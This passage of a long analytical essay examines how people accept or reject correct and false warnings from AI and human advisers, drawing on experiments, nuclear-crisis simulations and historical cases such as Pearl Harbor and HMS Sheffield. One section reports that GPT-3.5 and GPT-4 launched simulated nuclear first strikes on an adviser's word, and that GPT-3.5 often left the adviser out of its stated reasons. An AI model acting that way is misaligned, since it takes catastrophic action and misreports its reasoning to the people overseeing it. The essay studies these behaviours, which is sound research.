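| Share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of wrong-advice trials (estimate) | 18% | 8% |
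| Did not switch to correct advice | 718 | 229 |
| Share of all these trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Share of correct-advice trials (estimate) | 90% | 89% |

The estimates for wrong advice look sound. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on the wrong-advice trials alone, which predicts 18.2 per cent for civilians and 8.3 per cent for cadets. The estimates for correct advice are much harder to believe, because they would mean people ignored about nine in ten correct suggestions.

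This is probably because the 718 and 229 include people whose first answer was right. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked for advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals seem too large for that. With 702 civilians, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, we would expect about 1,560 trials with AI advice of any kind, close to the 1,592 in the table. We would expect 524 for the cadets, and the table has 516. If the totals do include every such trial, a cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

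The true rate of rejection depends on how often first answers were right. If three-quarters were right in both groups, correct advice would have followed a wrong first answer in only about 199 civilian trials and 65 cadet trials. Civilians would have kept the wrong answer in about 61 per cent of those trials and cadets in about 55 per cent. Civilians who started with the right answer would have abandoned it for wrong advice 24 per cent of the time, and cadets 10 per cent. People would still have rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, but by a smaller margin. The cadets' first answers were probably better than the civilians', in which case the cadets would also look better at accepting correct advice. The evidence that the two groups were equally averse to correct advice is therefore weak. The evidence that cadets followed wrong advice less often is much stronger.

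Participants who kept a wrong answer didn't necessarily distrust the AI either. Kahn and colleagues point out that they may have been confident in their first answer. The trials with a human analyst support this. Civilians switched in 12.1 per cent of trials after AI advice and 11.1 per cent after human advice, and cadets in 6.5 and 6.1 per cent. (The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, so the comparison between AI and human advice is more reliable than the rates themselves.) People who disliked algorithms in particular would have switched more often after human advice, but these participants mostly kept their first answer whichever source advised them.

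### Whether the cadets were better judges of AI

The advice in this experiment was no more accurate than chance, even when its source was described as "extensively tested." Anyone who could identify aircraft better than chance would have done best to ignore it. Rejecting it was hardly algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because the only evidence that the AI was reliable was a sentence about testing.

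Cadets also had more reason than civilians to trust themselves. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. If a person and an adviser make independent mistakes, the person should switch only when the adviser is right more often than they are. Someone who is right 52 per cent of the time should therefore switch for almost any adviser who seems competent. Some of the civilians' apparent bias may have been a sensible response to their low accuracy. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill.

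The cadets were also more often male (72 per cent, against 43 per cent of the civilians), and more of them had studied science or engineering. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took it in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little because identifying aircraft takes no knowledge of technology. That is a good argument about skill at the task but a weaker one about willingness to believe an AI, which may well have changed in those three years.

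The experiment compared people who had been through part of a West Point education with people who had not. Defense One (2026) reported the result as evidence that cadets can be trained to be suitably sceptical, but the experiment didn't train anyone, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that the education made the difference. Another possible reason is that the cadets had a lower opinion of AI's accuracy. Civilians who agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. People who disagree would probably switch less often, whether the advice was right or wrong.

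### Experience with AI in nine countries

The civilians came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to recognise when to check it. Psychologists call overconfidence among near-beginners the Dunning–Kruger effect. Horowitz and Kahn combined each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a single score. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20 per cent at the lowest score to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent at the highest.

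The curve has the predicted shape, but it shows how often people switched, not how often they were wrong. Because the advice was right only half the time, people who switched more accepted more of both the good and the bad advice. The drop in switching among the most experienced people shows better judgment only if they could tell good advice from bad.

There is some evidence that they could. Horowitz and Kahn checked whether participants who had scored below 60 per cent in practice corrected a mistake or introduced one when they switched. About half of the switches were corrections among those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. This measure leaves out everyone who wrongly refused to switch. There are also few people at the upper end of the curve, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

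People who got every practice aircraft right switched 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for people who got none right. Participants also switched slightly more often in the harder rounds, when they could see less. A nuclear alarm is more like the harder rounds, because nobody in a command centre can look at the missile and form a first opinion. Duty officers may therefore follow software more readily than the cadets did, unless they have raw sensor data to compare with its report.

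### Preferences for human or machine advice

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the experiments behind the term. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after the same mistake, so they chose the human forecaster. Users of nuclear warning software would see its false alarms, but the software would have no chance to regain their confidence by detecting a real attack.

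Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They measured the weight that people gave to advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For example, an analyst might put the chance of an attack at 20 per cent, see a software estimate of 80 per cent and settle on 35 per cent. The analyst has moved 15 points out of a possible 60, so the weight given to the software's estimate is 0.25. Logg and colleagues' participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, but they gave too little weight to advice in general, including the algorithm's.

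Later reviews suggest that the preference depends on the task. An analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, described by MIT Sloan, found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment, and tended to avoid it otherwise. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from studies of consumers and found a mild average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with the kind of product and the label researchers gave the AI. If leaders behave like these participants, they might trust software to recognise a rocket but not to judge whether another government has started a war.

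Experts also underuse AI because they already have an opinion of their own. The best measurements come from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists AI predictions for some cases and compared their diagnoses with what Bayes' rule would recommend. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also failed to account for how often they and the AI had drawn on the same evidence. As a result, AI help did not consistently improve their diagnoses.

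A warning officer could make both mistakes. An officer who thinks a hot spot is sunlight on cloud may give too little weight to software that classifies it as a rocket. If the officer already thinks it is a rocket, they may treat that classification as independent confirmation, although both judgments are based on the same satellite image.

### Soldiers and serving officers

Evidence from soldiers points more towards ignoring AI than towards obeying it. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. Shereshevsky (2026), one of its three authors, gives the main results in a Carnegie Endowment essay, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from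 human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

Heavier collateral damage raises F, the loss from acting wrongly, so it justifies demanding more certainty from any source. It does not by itself justify demanding more from an AI than from an officer. That extra caution would make sense if participants thought the AI was less reliable or expected more blame for following it. A low approval rate is also not necessarily a mistake, because participants may have been right to reject some of the strikes.

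*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment in which 81 officer cadets guarded a patrol with a simulated remote-controlled gun. Each cadet watched 12 short clips of a stranger approaching and was allowed to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. The researchers checked each decision against a right answer. Some clips carried labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a significant difference to the cadets' decisions.

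In one set of clips, cadets made more mistakes when the stranger carried a camera than when the stranger carried a rifle. The mistakes with cameras were shootings of harmless people, and correct labels did not noticeably reduce them. Here, ignoring a machine led to over-reaction. But Dobos and colleagues had told every participant that the labels might be wrong, which may have led the cadets to disregard them. With only 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. And the cadets could see the stranger for themselves, while a president would have to rely on other people's reports.

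Senior officers' opinions are better documented than their behaviour. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where future generals and admirals study. Each officer rated nine imaginary AI systems used in a large war. The survey randomly varied the systems' features to measure how much each feature affected trust, on a scale from 0 to 1.

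Average trust rose from 0.59 for moderately precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for carrying out strikes, so they might be fairly open to a tool that only gives warning. However, precision in this survey meant few false positives, and none of the features covered how many real targets a system would miss, so the survey measured officers' attitudes to false alarms but not to missed attacks.

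Only about 100 officers took part. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, a follow-up survey of nearly 500 trainee officers at civilian universities found that they trusted AI more than the senior officers did and would accept less accurate systems. This doesn't contradict the West Point result, because the survey compared trainees with older officers, whereas the West Point cadets were less easily misled than civilians of their own age. The surveys also asked for opinions about imaginary systems, and people may behave differently when a real one gives them advice.

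### Blame for acting and for failing to act

Omission bias is the tendency to blame harmful action more than harmful inaction, even when the results are the same. It is different from the errors of omission that automation bias can cause. Kahn and colleagues cite a meta-analysis and earlier experiments that consistently found omission bias. They think it helps explain why policy focuses on excessive trust in machines. A 2023 political declaration on military AI, endorsed by nearly 60 countries, calls for training to reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues argue that aversion to machine advice can do just as much harm. They cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew rejected a correct computer identification and shot down an airliner in 1988.

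A president with omission bias would need more certainty before launching. Suppose a mistaken launch has a loss of 1,000 and a missed response a loss of 100, so the action threshold is 90.9 per cent. A president who feels only half as responsible for harm caused by waiting would in effect count the loss from a missed response as 50. The threshold would then rise to 95.2 per cent, and a correct warning with a 93 per cent probability of attack would no longer be enough.

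The higher threshold is a bias only if the president, with time to think, would consider killing and failing to prevent deaths equally bad. Many people believe that killing is worse, and for them the higher threshold is correct.

Omission bias may also be weaker among people whose job is to act. Under Strategic Command's 2011 manual, warning crews commit a "mission failure" if they do not report a missile, so they may expect more blame for silence than for a false report. A president has no such rule, so crews could pass on doubtful alarms while a president in the same organisation hesitates to act on correct ones.

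A similar preference may have affected the West Point experiment. Participants who would rather be wrong by keeping an answer than by switching would reject advice from humans and AI alike, which is roughly what happened. This preference is not omission bias in the strict sense, because participants had to give a final answer whether or not they changed their first one. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) lists a related preference for the status quo among the causes of algorithm aversion, along with the wish to stay in control and moral qualms about leaving a decision to a machine.

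### What changed each error

Telling people that an adviser was well tested made them more willing to switch. Among the West Point cadets, the switching rate rose from 4.6 to 8.5 per cent. In the nine-country study, it rose by less than 2 percentage points for AI advice. Since the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong, the label would have led people to accept more right advice and more wrong advice. In signal detection terms, it lowered their threshold for accepting advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. If a real system deserved the label, accepting more of its advice would usually help, but users would also be more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

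Explanations may have a similar effect. When the Israeli researchers gave participants more detail about a target, the gap between human and AI advice disappeared. Their abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), adds that explanations led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. A president who has a few minutes and knows the warning system poorly, as Winnefeld expects, would be at risk of such misplaced trust.

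*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports that people also use algorithms more if they can adjust the result, even slightly. Allowing adjustments could be an easy way to reduce aversion in ordinary forecasting, but it is riskier near an action threshold, where slight changes matter. If the threshold for launching is 99 per cent, an analyst who lowers a correct figure of 99.5 per cent to 97 changes the decision despite mostly agreeing with the machine.

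More accurate software can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which participants made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software can still do less harm overall. Suppose one program makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases and its wary users catch 6, so 4 get through. A better program makes 2 mistakes in 100 cases and its relaxed users catch neither, so they look more biased even though half as many mistakes get through.

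None of these experiments has shown a change that reduced both errors in the same people. The most promising result is the nine-country finding that people with more AI background made more useful switches, but it compares different people and ignores those who wrongly kept their first judgment. Experimenters could test training by randomly assigning some warning crews to it and recording each officer's judgment before and after the software's report. They would also need to make attacks rare. Half of the advice in the aircraft task was wrong, whereas a real warning crew might see thousands of harmless events and never an attack. People who have learned to expect no attack may respond very differently to a correct alarm.

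## Simulated decisions about an incoming nuclear attack

Classifying aircraft is very different from deciding how to respond to a nuclear attack. A few researchers have tried to simulate that decision by giving people the information, choices and deadline a president would have. Governments have done the same in secret exercises, occasionally with real leaders taking part.

### The Nuclear Biscuit

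Political scientist Sharon Weiner of American University and researcher Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg built a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit, named after the card that carries the president's launch codes. *15 minutes to save the world* (Borger, 2021) is a Guardian journalist's account of trying it.

In the simulation, a siren goes off in the Oval Office and an officer leads the participant, who plays the president, down to a bunker. A voice reports that sensors have detected 299 missiles launched from Russia, which analysts believe "with high confidence" are heading for the United States, most likely for its missile silos. About two million Americans would die. Another voice talks over the report to say that helicopters are coming. The siren continues until the participant remembers that a president can order someone to turn it off. With less than 13 minutes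 left, a general warns that the country will lose all its land-based missiles if the president doesn't decide before time runs out.

An aide then lays out three options. The smallest strike, on missile silos and the main submarine and bomber bases, would kill 5 to 15 million Russians. A larger version would kill 10 to 25 million. The third would also target war industries and the Russian leadership, and would kill 30 to 45 million.

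Borger asked whether a cyber attack could have caused the warning, and nobody could rule it out. Borger then rejected all three options and ordered a strike on Russia's remaining weapons, to begin only after the first missiles had landed. The simulation ends without showing what happens next.

Kütt told Borger that the great majority of people had picked one of the three strikes and that very few had decided not to respond. The main data come from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals who took part between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. CISAC's *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (2024), a notice for Weiner's talk at Stanford, describes the work as one experiment and two controlled observations.

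Sources differ on the share of participants who launched. A press account reports that 90 per cent of the 79 participants in the controlled experiment chose to launch. Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a 2026 podcast interview with Weiner, puts the share at two-thirds. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because 90 per cent of 79 people implies a true rate between about 81 and 95 per cent. The lower figure may include other sessions or count delayed responses like Borger's differently.

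Full results would settle this, but the Princeton project page still listed them as due in 2024 when that date had begun to look unlikely. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) is a data archive deposit containing transcripts of the sessions and interviews. Its release was delayed until December 2025, and it listed no related publication. For now, the safest reading is that a clear majority launched.

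Many participants launched despite having doubts about the warning, although such doubts are usually expected to hold a president back. Weiner told Borger that participants felt uncertain and wished they knew more, but also felt pressure to decide. She thought some picked an option because they wanted the experience to end.

That is evidence against the idea that an unsure president would do nothing, but it doesn't show how often people would fail to act on a correct warning. The simulation never established whether the attack was real, so nobody can score a launch as right or wrong. Borger's order to wait for the first explosions would count as a refusal to launch immediately, but it was a reasonable response to a real attack if the submarines and the command system survived. The simulation also had no AI adviser for participants to believe or doubt.

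### What the script did to the choices

The options on the desk were all nuclear strikes. Participants could refuse them all, but they had to think of that themselves while several people talked at once.

Weiner tested this in a separate survey experiment. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people declined to launch when "don't launch" appeared as an option. Those who switched would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concludes that they had wanted not to launch but hadn't thought to ask for an option they weren't offered. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, make the stronger claim that many people choose a "no launch" option when they can see it, but most retaliate when they can't. Neither account gives percentages, and Slovic and colleagues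 list the study as a manuscript.

A very destructive option can also make a smaller strike look moderate. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes survey experiments in which 2,957 American adults imagined a ground war with Iran. They first chose between continuing the war and a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or two million civilians. Later they chose among the war and both strikes. More people then chose the 100,000-death strike, including some who had rejected nuclear use at first. The third option in the Nuclear Biscuit could have the same effect, since 5 million deaths look restrained next to 45 million. But the Iran scenario was about using nuclear weapons first, without a countdown, so the effect may not be the same size in the Nuclear Biscuit.

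The menu is not obviously unrealistic, because Pentagon briefing papers from 1977 also set out three responses to a surprise missile attack, according to documents that the National Security Archive published in 2024. At least two of those responses were major attacks, probably with hundreds of warheads or more. Censors have blacked out so much of the text that we can't tell how prominently the papers presented the option of waiting.

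Weiner argues that a president's options should always include "do not launch", shown as clearly as the strike options, and says there is no harm in this. Including "do not launch" would probably prevent some mistaken launches. But it would also make a president more likely to choose not to launch during a real attack, because listing the option doesn't help the president tell whether the missiles exist. The harm would then depend on what an immediate launch could have achieved, which may be very little.

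The countdown, by contrast, encouraged a launch. The general stated as fact that the country would lose its entire land-based missile force if it waited, although some simulations suggest that hundreds of those missiles would survive. The general thus exaggerated M, the action threshold's term for the loss from failing to act on a true warning. People do respond to such losses. In the Iran surveys, support for a nuclear strike rose with the number of American troops it would save. An aide in the Nuclear Biscuit also asked Borger how a president who failed to respond could face the country. The designers would have to vary the countdown and these speeches separately to tell their effects apart.

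Weiner and Kütt had a political purpose as well as a scientific one. In Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, Weiner says they hoped to raise awareness of the dangers of American nuclear policy. Global Zero, which helped to pay for the project, campaigns to end launch on warning. These political aims are a reason to want a second version of the script, written by people who think the present system works, though they are no reason to think that Weiner and Kütt misreported anyone's choice.

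The participants were students and policy professionals rather than presidents, though the difference in experience may be small. Weiner and Kütt found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills. A bigger difference is that a volunteer in a headset knows nobody will die. More than 30 senior congressional staff also tried the simulation in January 2022, but in demonstrations held after the main data collection, according to *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*, a notice from Kütt's institute, IFSH.

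### An AI adviser that had always been right

*AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes a smaller experiment in which an AI adviser was central to the decision. The experiment recreated a version of the problem Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983, when a machine reported an attack and the other evidence did not support it.

The 113 participants read about five crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had 1 minute 45 seconds to study 25 warning indicators. They estimated the chance that North Korea would launch and decided whether to launch a nuclear strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

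One group worked without an AI. A second saw risk estimates, supposedly from a specialised language model, that proved sound in all four practice crises. A third saw similar estimates, except that in one practice crisis the AI gave an absurdly high risk for a plainly calm situation. In the fifth crisis, the indicators again looked fairly harmless, but the AI estimated a 67 per cent chance of attack and recommended striking first.

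| Experience with the AI | Share who launched in the fifth crisis | Probable number of people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI right in all four practice crises | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI failed in one practice crisis | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The numbers of people are reconstructed from Tao's percentages and the total of 113. The rate more than tripled after good experience with the AI, but the experiment was small. The difference depends on about eight people, and a rough 95 per cent interval for it runs from 5 to 41 percentage points.

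Tao calls the increase automation bias. The participants could see all the data that the AI had used, so they had good reason to suspect the AI when its assessment differed greatly from theirs. But Tao did not include a group that received the same advice from a human expert, and acknowledges that people might have followed an expert just as readily.

Whether people launched also depended on how sure they thought they needed to be. Across the experiment, people switched from waiting to launching when they put the chance of attack at about 61 per cent. By the formula for the action threshold, switching at that point means treating a mistaken first strike as only about 1.6 times as bad as failing to prevent a real attack. The AI's 67 per cent was just high enough to justify launching for anyone with that threshold who believed it. A president with a threshold of 90 per cent could have trusted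 the AI completely and still waited.

Striking first also differs from answering missiles already in flight because it might stop an attack from happening, which raises M and lowers the threshold.

Tao repeated the experiment with two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each ten times per condition. Without an AI adviser, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With an adviser that had always been right, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 didn't mention the adviser in its reasons. An officer who used one model to check another could therefore mistake copied advice for a second opinion. Both models are now very old. *AI Arms and Influence*, a 2026 study by Kenneth Payne, put much newer ones through simulated nuclear crises. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of that study, describes random accidents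 that made a model's chosen action more aggressive without its opponent knowing that the escalation was unintended. Such accidents test how models interpret an enemy's actions, rather than how they decide whether a warning is true.

### Whether the training would make people miss a real attack

Seeing the AI fail brought the launch rate back to that of people who had no AI. Tao presents this as a way to protect nuclear operators against automation bias, but calls the evidence tentative. However, every participant in the fifth crisis faced a false warning, and Tao did not test a correct AI warning that the indicators did not support.

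If North Korea really had been about to launch in the fifth crisis, the participants would have seen the same indicators, the same 67 per cent figure and the same recommendation, so they would have made the same choices. About 31 per cent of those with a good experience of the AI would have acted on the correct warning, compared with 9 per cent of those who had seen it fail. When a real attack looks the same as this false alarm, the training therefore reduces correct responses to the attack by as much as it reduces mistaken responses to the false alarm.

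Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often such a screen means an attack. If one in a thousand does, the training prevents far more errors than it causes. People who had seen the AI fail might still recognise an attack if the indicators looked alarming. They would be most likely to miss an attack that the AI had detected from a pattern no human could see, and finding such patterns is one of the main reasons for using AI.

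In both the practice failure and the final test, the AI reported a high risk while the indicators looked calm. Participants may have learned only that this combination means a fault, rather than how to judge the AI better in general. They also saw the AI fail once in four attempts, so it was sensible to distrust it. An officer who learned the same distrust from a staged failure would be far too sceptical of a system that raised one false alarm in 10,000 harmless events.

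Tao's existing data might show whether the AI's failure made people less willing to act on correct high-risk reports. The order of the four practice crises was random, so some people in the third group saw other high-risk reports before the AI failed and others saw them afterwards. If any of those reports were correct, researchers could compare how the two sets of people responded to them. The group had 44 people, so the comparison would detect only a large effect.

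### Leaders in exercises

Leonid Brezhnev reportedly hesitated to launch missiles during an exercise in 1972. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, interviewed General Andrian Danilevich, who served on the Soviet General Staff and said he had stood close to Brezhnev during the exercise. Officers first reported that a simulated American first strike had killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 per cent of industry. Brezhnev then had to press a button that would launch three missiles with dummy warheads. Danilevich remembered him turning pale, his hand trembling, and asking the defence minister several times whether it was really only an exercise.

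This is eyewitness testimony, but Danilevich gave it on tape 20 years later. A 1990 interview, recorded only in notes, describes the same trembling, which shows that the story was consistent but doesn't provide a second witness. The interviewers also warned that many Soviet officers were uncomfortable with the interview process and that the interview records vary in quality.

If the account is accurate, Brezhnev hesitated because he was afraid that pressing the button might do real harm. He had no warning to doubt, since the exercise took the attack as given. His reaction therefore suggests that some leaders would hesitate even after accepting that missiles were on the way. Volunteers in a headset can't reproduce his fear, because they have no reason to think their launch might be real. Danilevich thought the Soviet Union would have used its weapons past a certain point, especially under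 Nikita Khrushchev, Brezhnev's predecessor, though he also said that in practice "you might not find the man who will press that button."

The General Staff changed the information it gave leaders after this exercise. Danilevich said that later studies assumed more warheads would fail or miss, which artificially reduced the predicted destruction and made nuclear war look more acceptable. A leader's willingness to act on a warning can therefore depend on assumptions that planners made long before it arrived.

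Carter took part in a drill called Ivory Item on 6 October 1977, the first missile-attack exercise to include an American president. More than 20 people were on the line, and Carter asked how he could take advice from people he didn't know. The National Security Archive thinks he probably ordered retaliation, but nobody outside government knows whether any order came before or after the simulated missiles landed. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs told participants to destroy any tapes and transcripts.

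The rehearsals for that drill showed a simpler cause of delay, which was difficulty getting people onto a call. Once, the defense secretary could not get all the commanders onto a secure call. Another time, the duty officer contacted the White House switchboard too late for Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to join. Delays like these can be mistaken for hesitation even when nobody doubts the warning.

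The evidence about Ronald Reagan is weaker than his reputation suggests. Before he took office, his advisers wondered whether he would retaliate on a warning, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*. He took part in a simulated missile-attack conference in November 1981, but there is no record of what he decided, if anything. In March 1982, he watched a large exercise called Ivy League 82, in which the former secretary of state William Rogers played the president. According to press leaks, a Soviet strike killed the simulated president, and the former CIA director Richard Helms, playing the vice president, ordered the response. Thomas Reed, an aide who was there, later described Reagan seeing a map of the country turn into "a sea of red". The archive says Reagan's opinion of the exercise remains unknown.

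### Why the evidence points in different directions

Winnefeld expects a president to be uncertain, but not necessarily to refuse to launch. This is compatible with the results of the Nuclear Biscuit simulation, in which participants reported doubt and most of them launched. The exercises Winnefeld watched may not have included a president, since, according to Borger, presidents have often sent stand-ins.

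A president who doubts a warning might still order a launch if, as Blair argues, the procedures can "steamroll" a president into giving the order. The Nuclear Biscuit reproduces that pressure, but it can't show how a president would resist it when real lives are at stake. Weiner told Borger that people rely more on mental shortcuts when the stakes are high, so real fear might make a president more likely to follow the script, or less willing to touch the button, as Brezhnev was.

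Tao's participants mostly refused to launch, even when a trusted AI recommended it, but they faced a different decision from participants in the Nuclear Biscuit. They had evidence that contradicted the AI, "do not launch" was one of two answers, and no missiles were in the air. In the Nuclear Biscuit, the sensors and staff all indicated an attack, every printed option was a strike, and time was limited. Launch rates from the two simulations therefore can't be compared as measures of how much people trust warnings.

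### A simulation that could measure both errors

In a better simulation, researchers would decide in advance whether each attack was real, and give some participants a correct AI warning and others a false one. The two kinds of warning would have to look alike at first, because if the false ones always looked odd, participants could score well just by spotting that pattern. Radar data could arrive a few minutes later and support the AI in most real attacks but only a few false ones, so that participants could gain useful information by waiting.

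Participants would also need more than two choices. They should be able to move the president, disperse bombers, prepare a delayed response or launch at once, with "do not launch" on the same page. The experimenters would record each person's estimate of the chance of attack separately from the action they chose, as Tao did. Otherwise they could not tell someone who disbelieved a correct warning from someone who believed it and decided that launching would achieve nothing.

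Other groups would receive identical reports from human analysts, to show whether any doubt was specific to AI. Some groups would train with an AI that had raised a false alarm, some with one that had missed an attack, and some with one that had done neither. The time limit and the advisers' speeches would also vary at random.

An experiment would need about 390 people in each group, far more than either simulation had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 50 per cent in the share who act on a true warning. Researchers could find that many volunteers for an online survey, but not enough former officials or warning officers for a simulation that uses a headset. A practical compromise would be to test the training and the wording of reports on a large sample, then run the full simulation with a few dozen officers to see whether they behave very differently from that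 sample.

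## Correct warnings that people disregarded

The record of conventional wars, unlike the nuclear record, includes correct warnings that arrived in time but that the people responsible did not act on. Inquiries later questioned many of those people, so we often know almost minute by minute what they had heard and why they doubted it.

### Thirty minutes at Pearl Harbor

American analysts had misread the radio silence of Japan's aircraft carriers. On 7 December 1941, those carriers launched their aircraft north of Oahu, the Hawaiian island where much of the US Pacific Fleet was in Pearl Harbor. Two army privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, were operating a mobile radar at Opana, near the island's north shore. Their shift ended at 7:00, but their truck to breakfast was late, so they left the radar running.

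At 7:02, Lockard saw a larger echo than any he had seen before, according to the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard, Signal Corps, United States Army*. He first thought the set was faulty, much as Petrov later suspected a report that seemed too clear. But Lockard could test his suspicion by checking the equipment. He found nothing wrong and concluded that a large flight of aircraft was 136 miles away.

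Elliott telephoned the information centre at Fort Shafter, where the staff who plotted radar reports had just left for breakfast. The switchboard operator broke regulations by leaving his post to look for someone, and found Lieutenant Kermit Tyler. The operator reported back that everything was all right. Lockard then asked to speak to Tyler and gave him the direction, distance and apparent size of the flight. Lockard and Elliott, both privates, argued as far as they "thought was reasonably safe".

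Tyler testified that the call came at about 7:20 (Roberts Commission, *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler, Air Corps, United States Army*). He thought for a moment, said "Well, don't worry about it", and told nobody else. The National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site* puts the start of the attack at 7:50, half an hour later. It also puts Elliott's first call at 7:06, so either the privates lost some time finding an officer or somebody misremembered.

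Tyler had several reasons to think the aircraft were friendly. Before dawn he had heard a radio station on the air and taken it as a sign that American B-17 bombers were flying in from the mainland. Some were due that morning. The Navy kept its movements secret, so the aircraft could also have come from an American carrier. Lockard's radar routinely tracked patrols, airliners and practice flights. In peacetime, a large friendly flight was a much likelier explanation than a Japanese raid.

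That gave Tyler reason to doubt that the aircraft were hostile, but he should still have passed the report on. Even if he thought there was only a 1 in 100 chance of an attack, that was ample reason to telephone a superior, because a false alarm would at worst have disturbed someone's Sunday morning. Tyler probably never thought about the choice that way. He was the only officer in the building, had seen the plotting board in use once before, and admitted to having very little idea of his duties. Major Bergquist, who had sent him there, told the Army Pearl Harbor Board that the centre was not operating as an information centre should, though it could have been used.

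The raid killed about 2,400 Americans, and a different answer from Tyler could have prevented only some of those deaths. He had no pilots standing by, but thirty minutes' warning would have let ships close their watertight doors, gunners fetch ammunition and a few fighters take off.

An ignored warning may still contain information that people need after the attack begins. Elliott's plot showed where the raiders had come from, and therefore roughly where their carriers were. When the commission asked Tyler why he hadn't passed it on once the bombs were falling, he said it had not occurred to him at the time, though he remembered telling someone later in the confusion.

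### The destroyer that did not react

During the Falklands War, two Argentine jets flew low towards the British fleet on 4 May 1982. The destroyer HMS Glasgow detected them about 45 nautical miles away and broadcast the codeword for a missile attack. Her crew went to action stations and fired chaff, clouds of metal strips that can draw a missile off its target. The crew of her sister ship, HMS Sheffield, did neither. An Exocet missile fired from 20 to 30 miles away hit Sheffield. Exocets fly at a little under the speed of sound, so it would have taken about two minutes to arrive.

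Drawing on the board of inquiry's report, Beedall writes in *Peace and the Royal Navy* that the officer in charge of air defence had gone for a coffee and his assistant was in the toilet. The senior officer left in the operations room did not react to Glasgow's warning, "partly through inexperience, but more importantly from inadequacy". Officers on the bridge were "mesmerised" by the sight of the missiles and did not broadcast an alarm.

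Personal failings only partly explain this, because the ship's officers had also received doubtful alarms before. They had believed for two days that others were exaggerating the Exocet threat, and had already dismissed one alert as false. Officers on the carrier HMS Invincible, which coordinated the fleet's air defence, saw the new contacts on their own screens. They sent fighters to investigate and declared the contacts false after the fighters found nothing.

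Sheffield's own instruments did not confirm the warning either, but they were unlikely to detect the attack. Her long-range radar could not detect aircraft flying that low, and a transmission from her satellite equipment was blocking the receiver that might have picked up the jets' radar. Petrov's colleagues in 1983 also had empty radar screens in the first minutes, though his alarm was false and the Sheffield warning was correct. In both cases, the lack of a second detection was only weak evidence against an attack.

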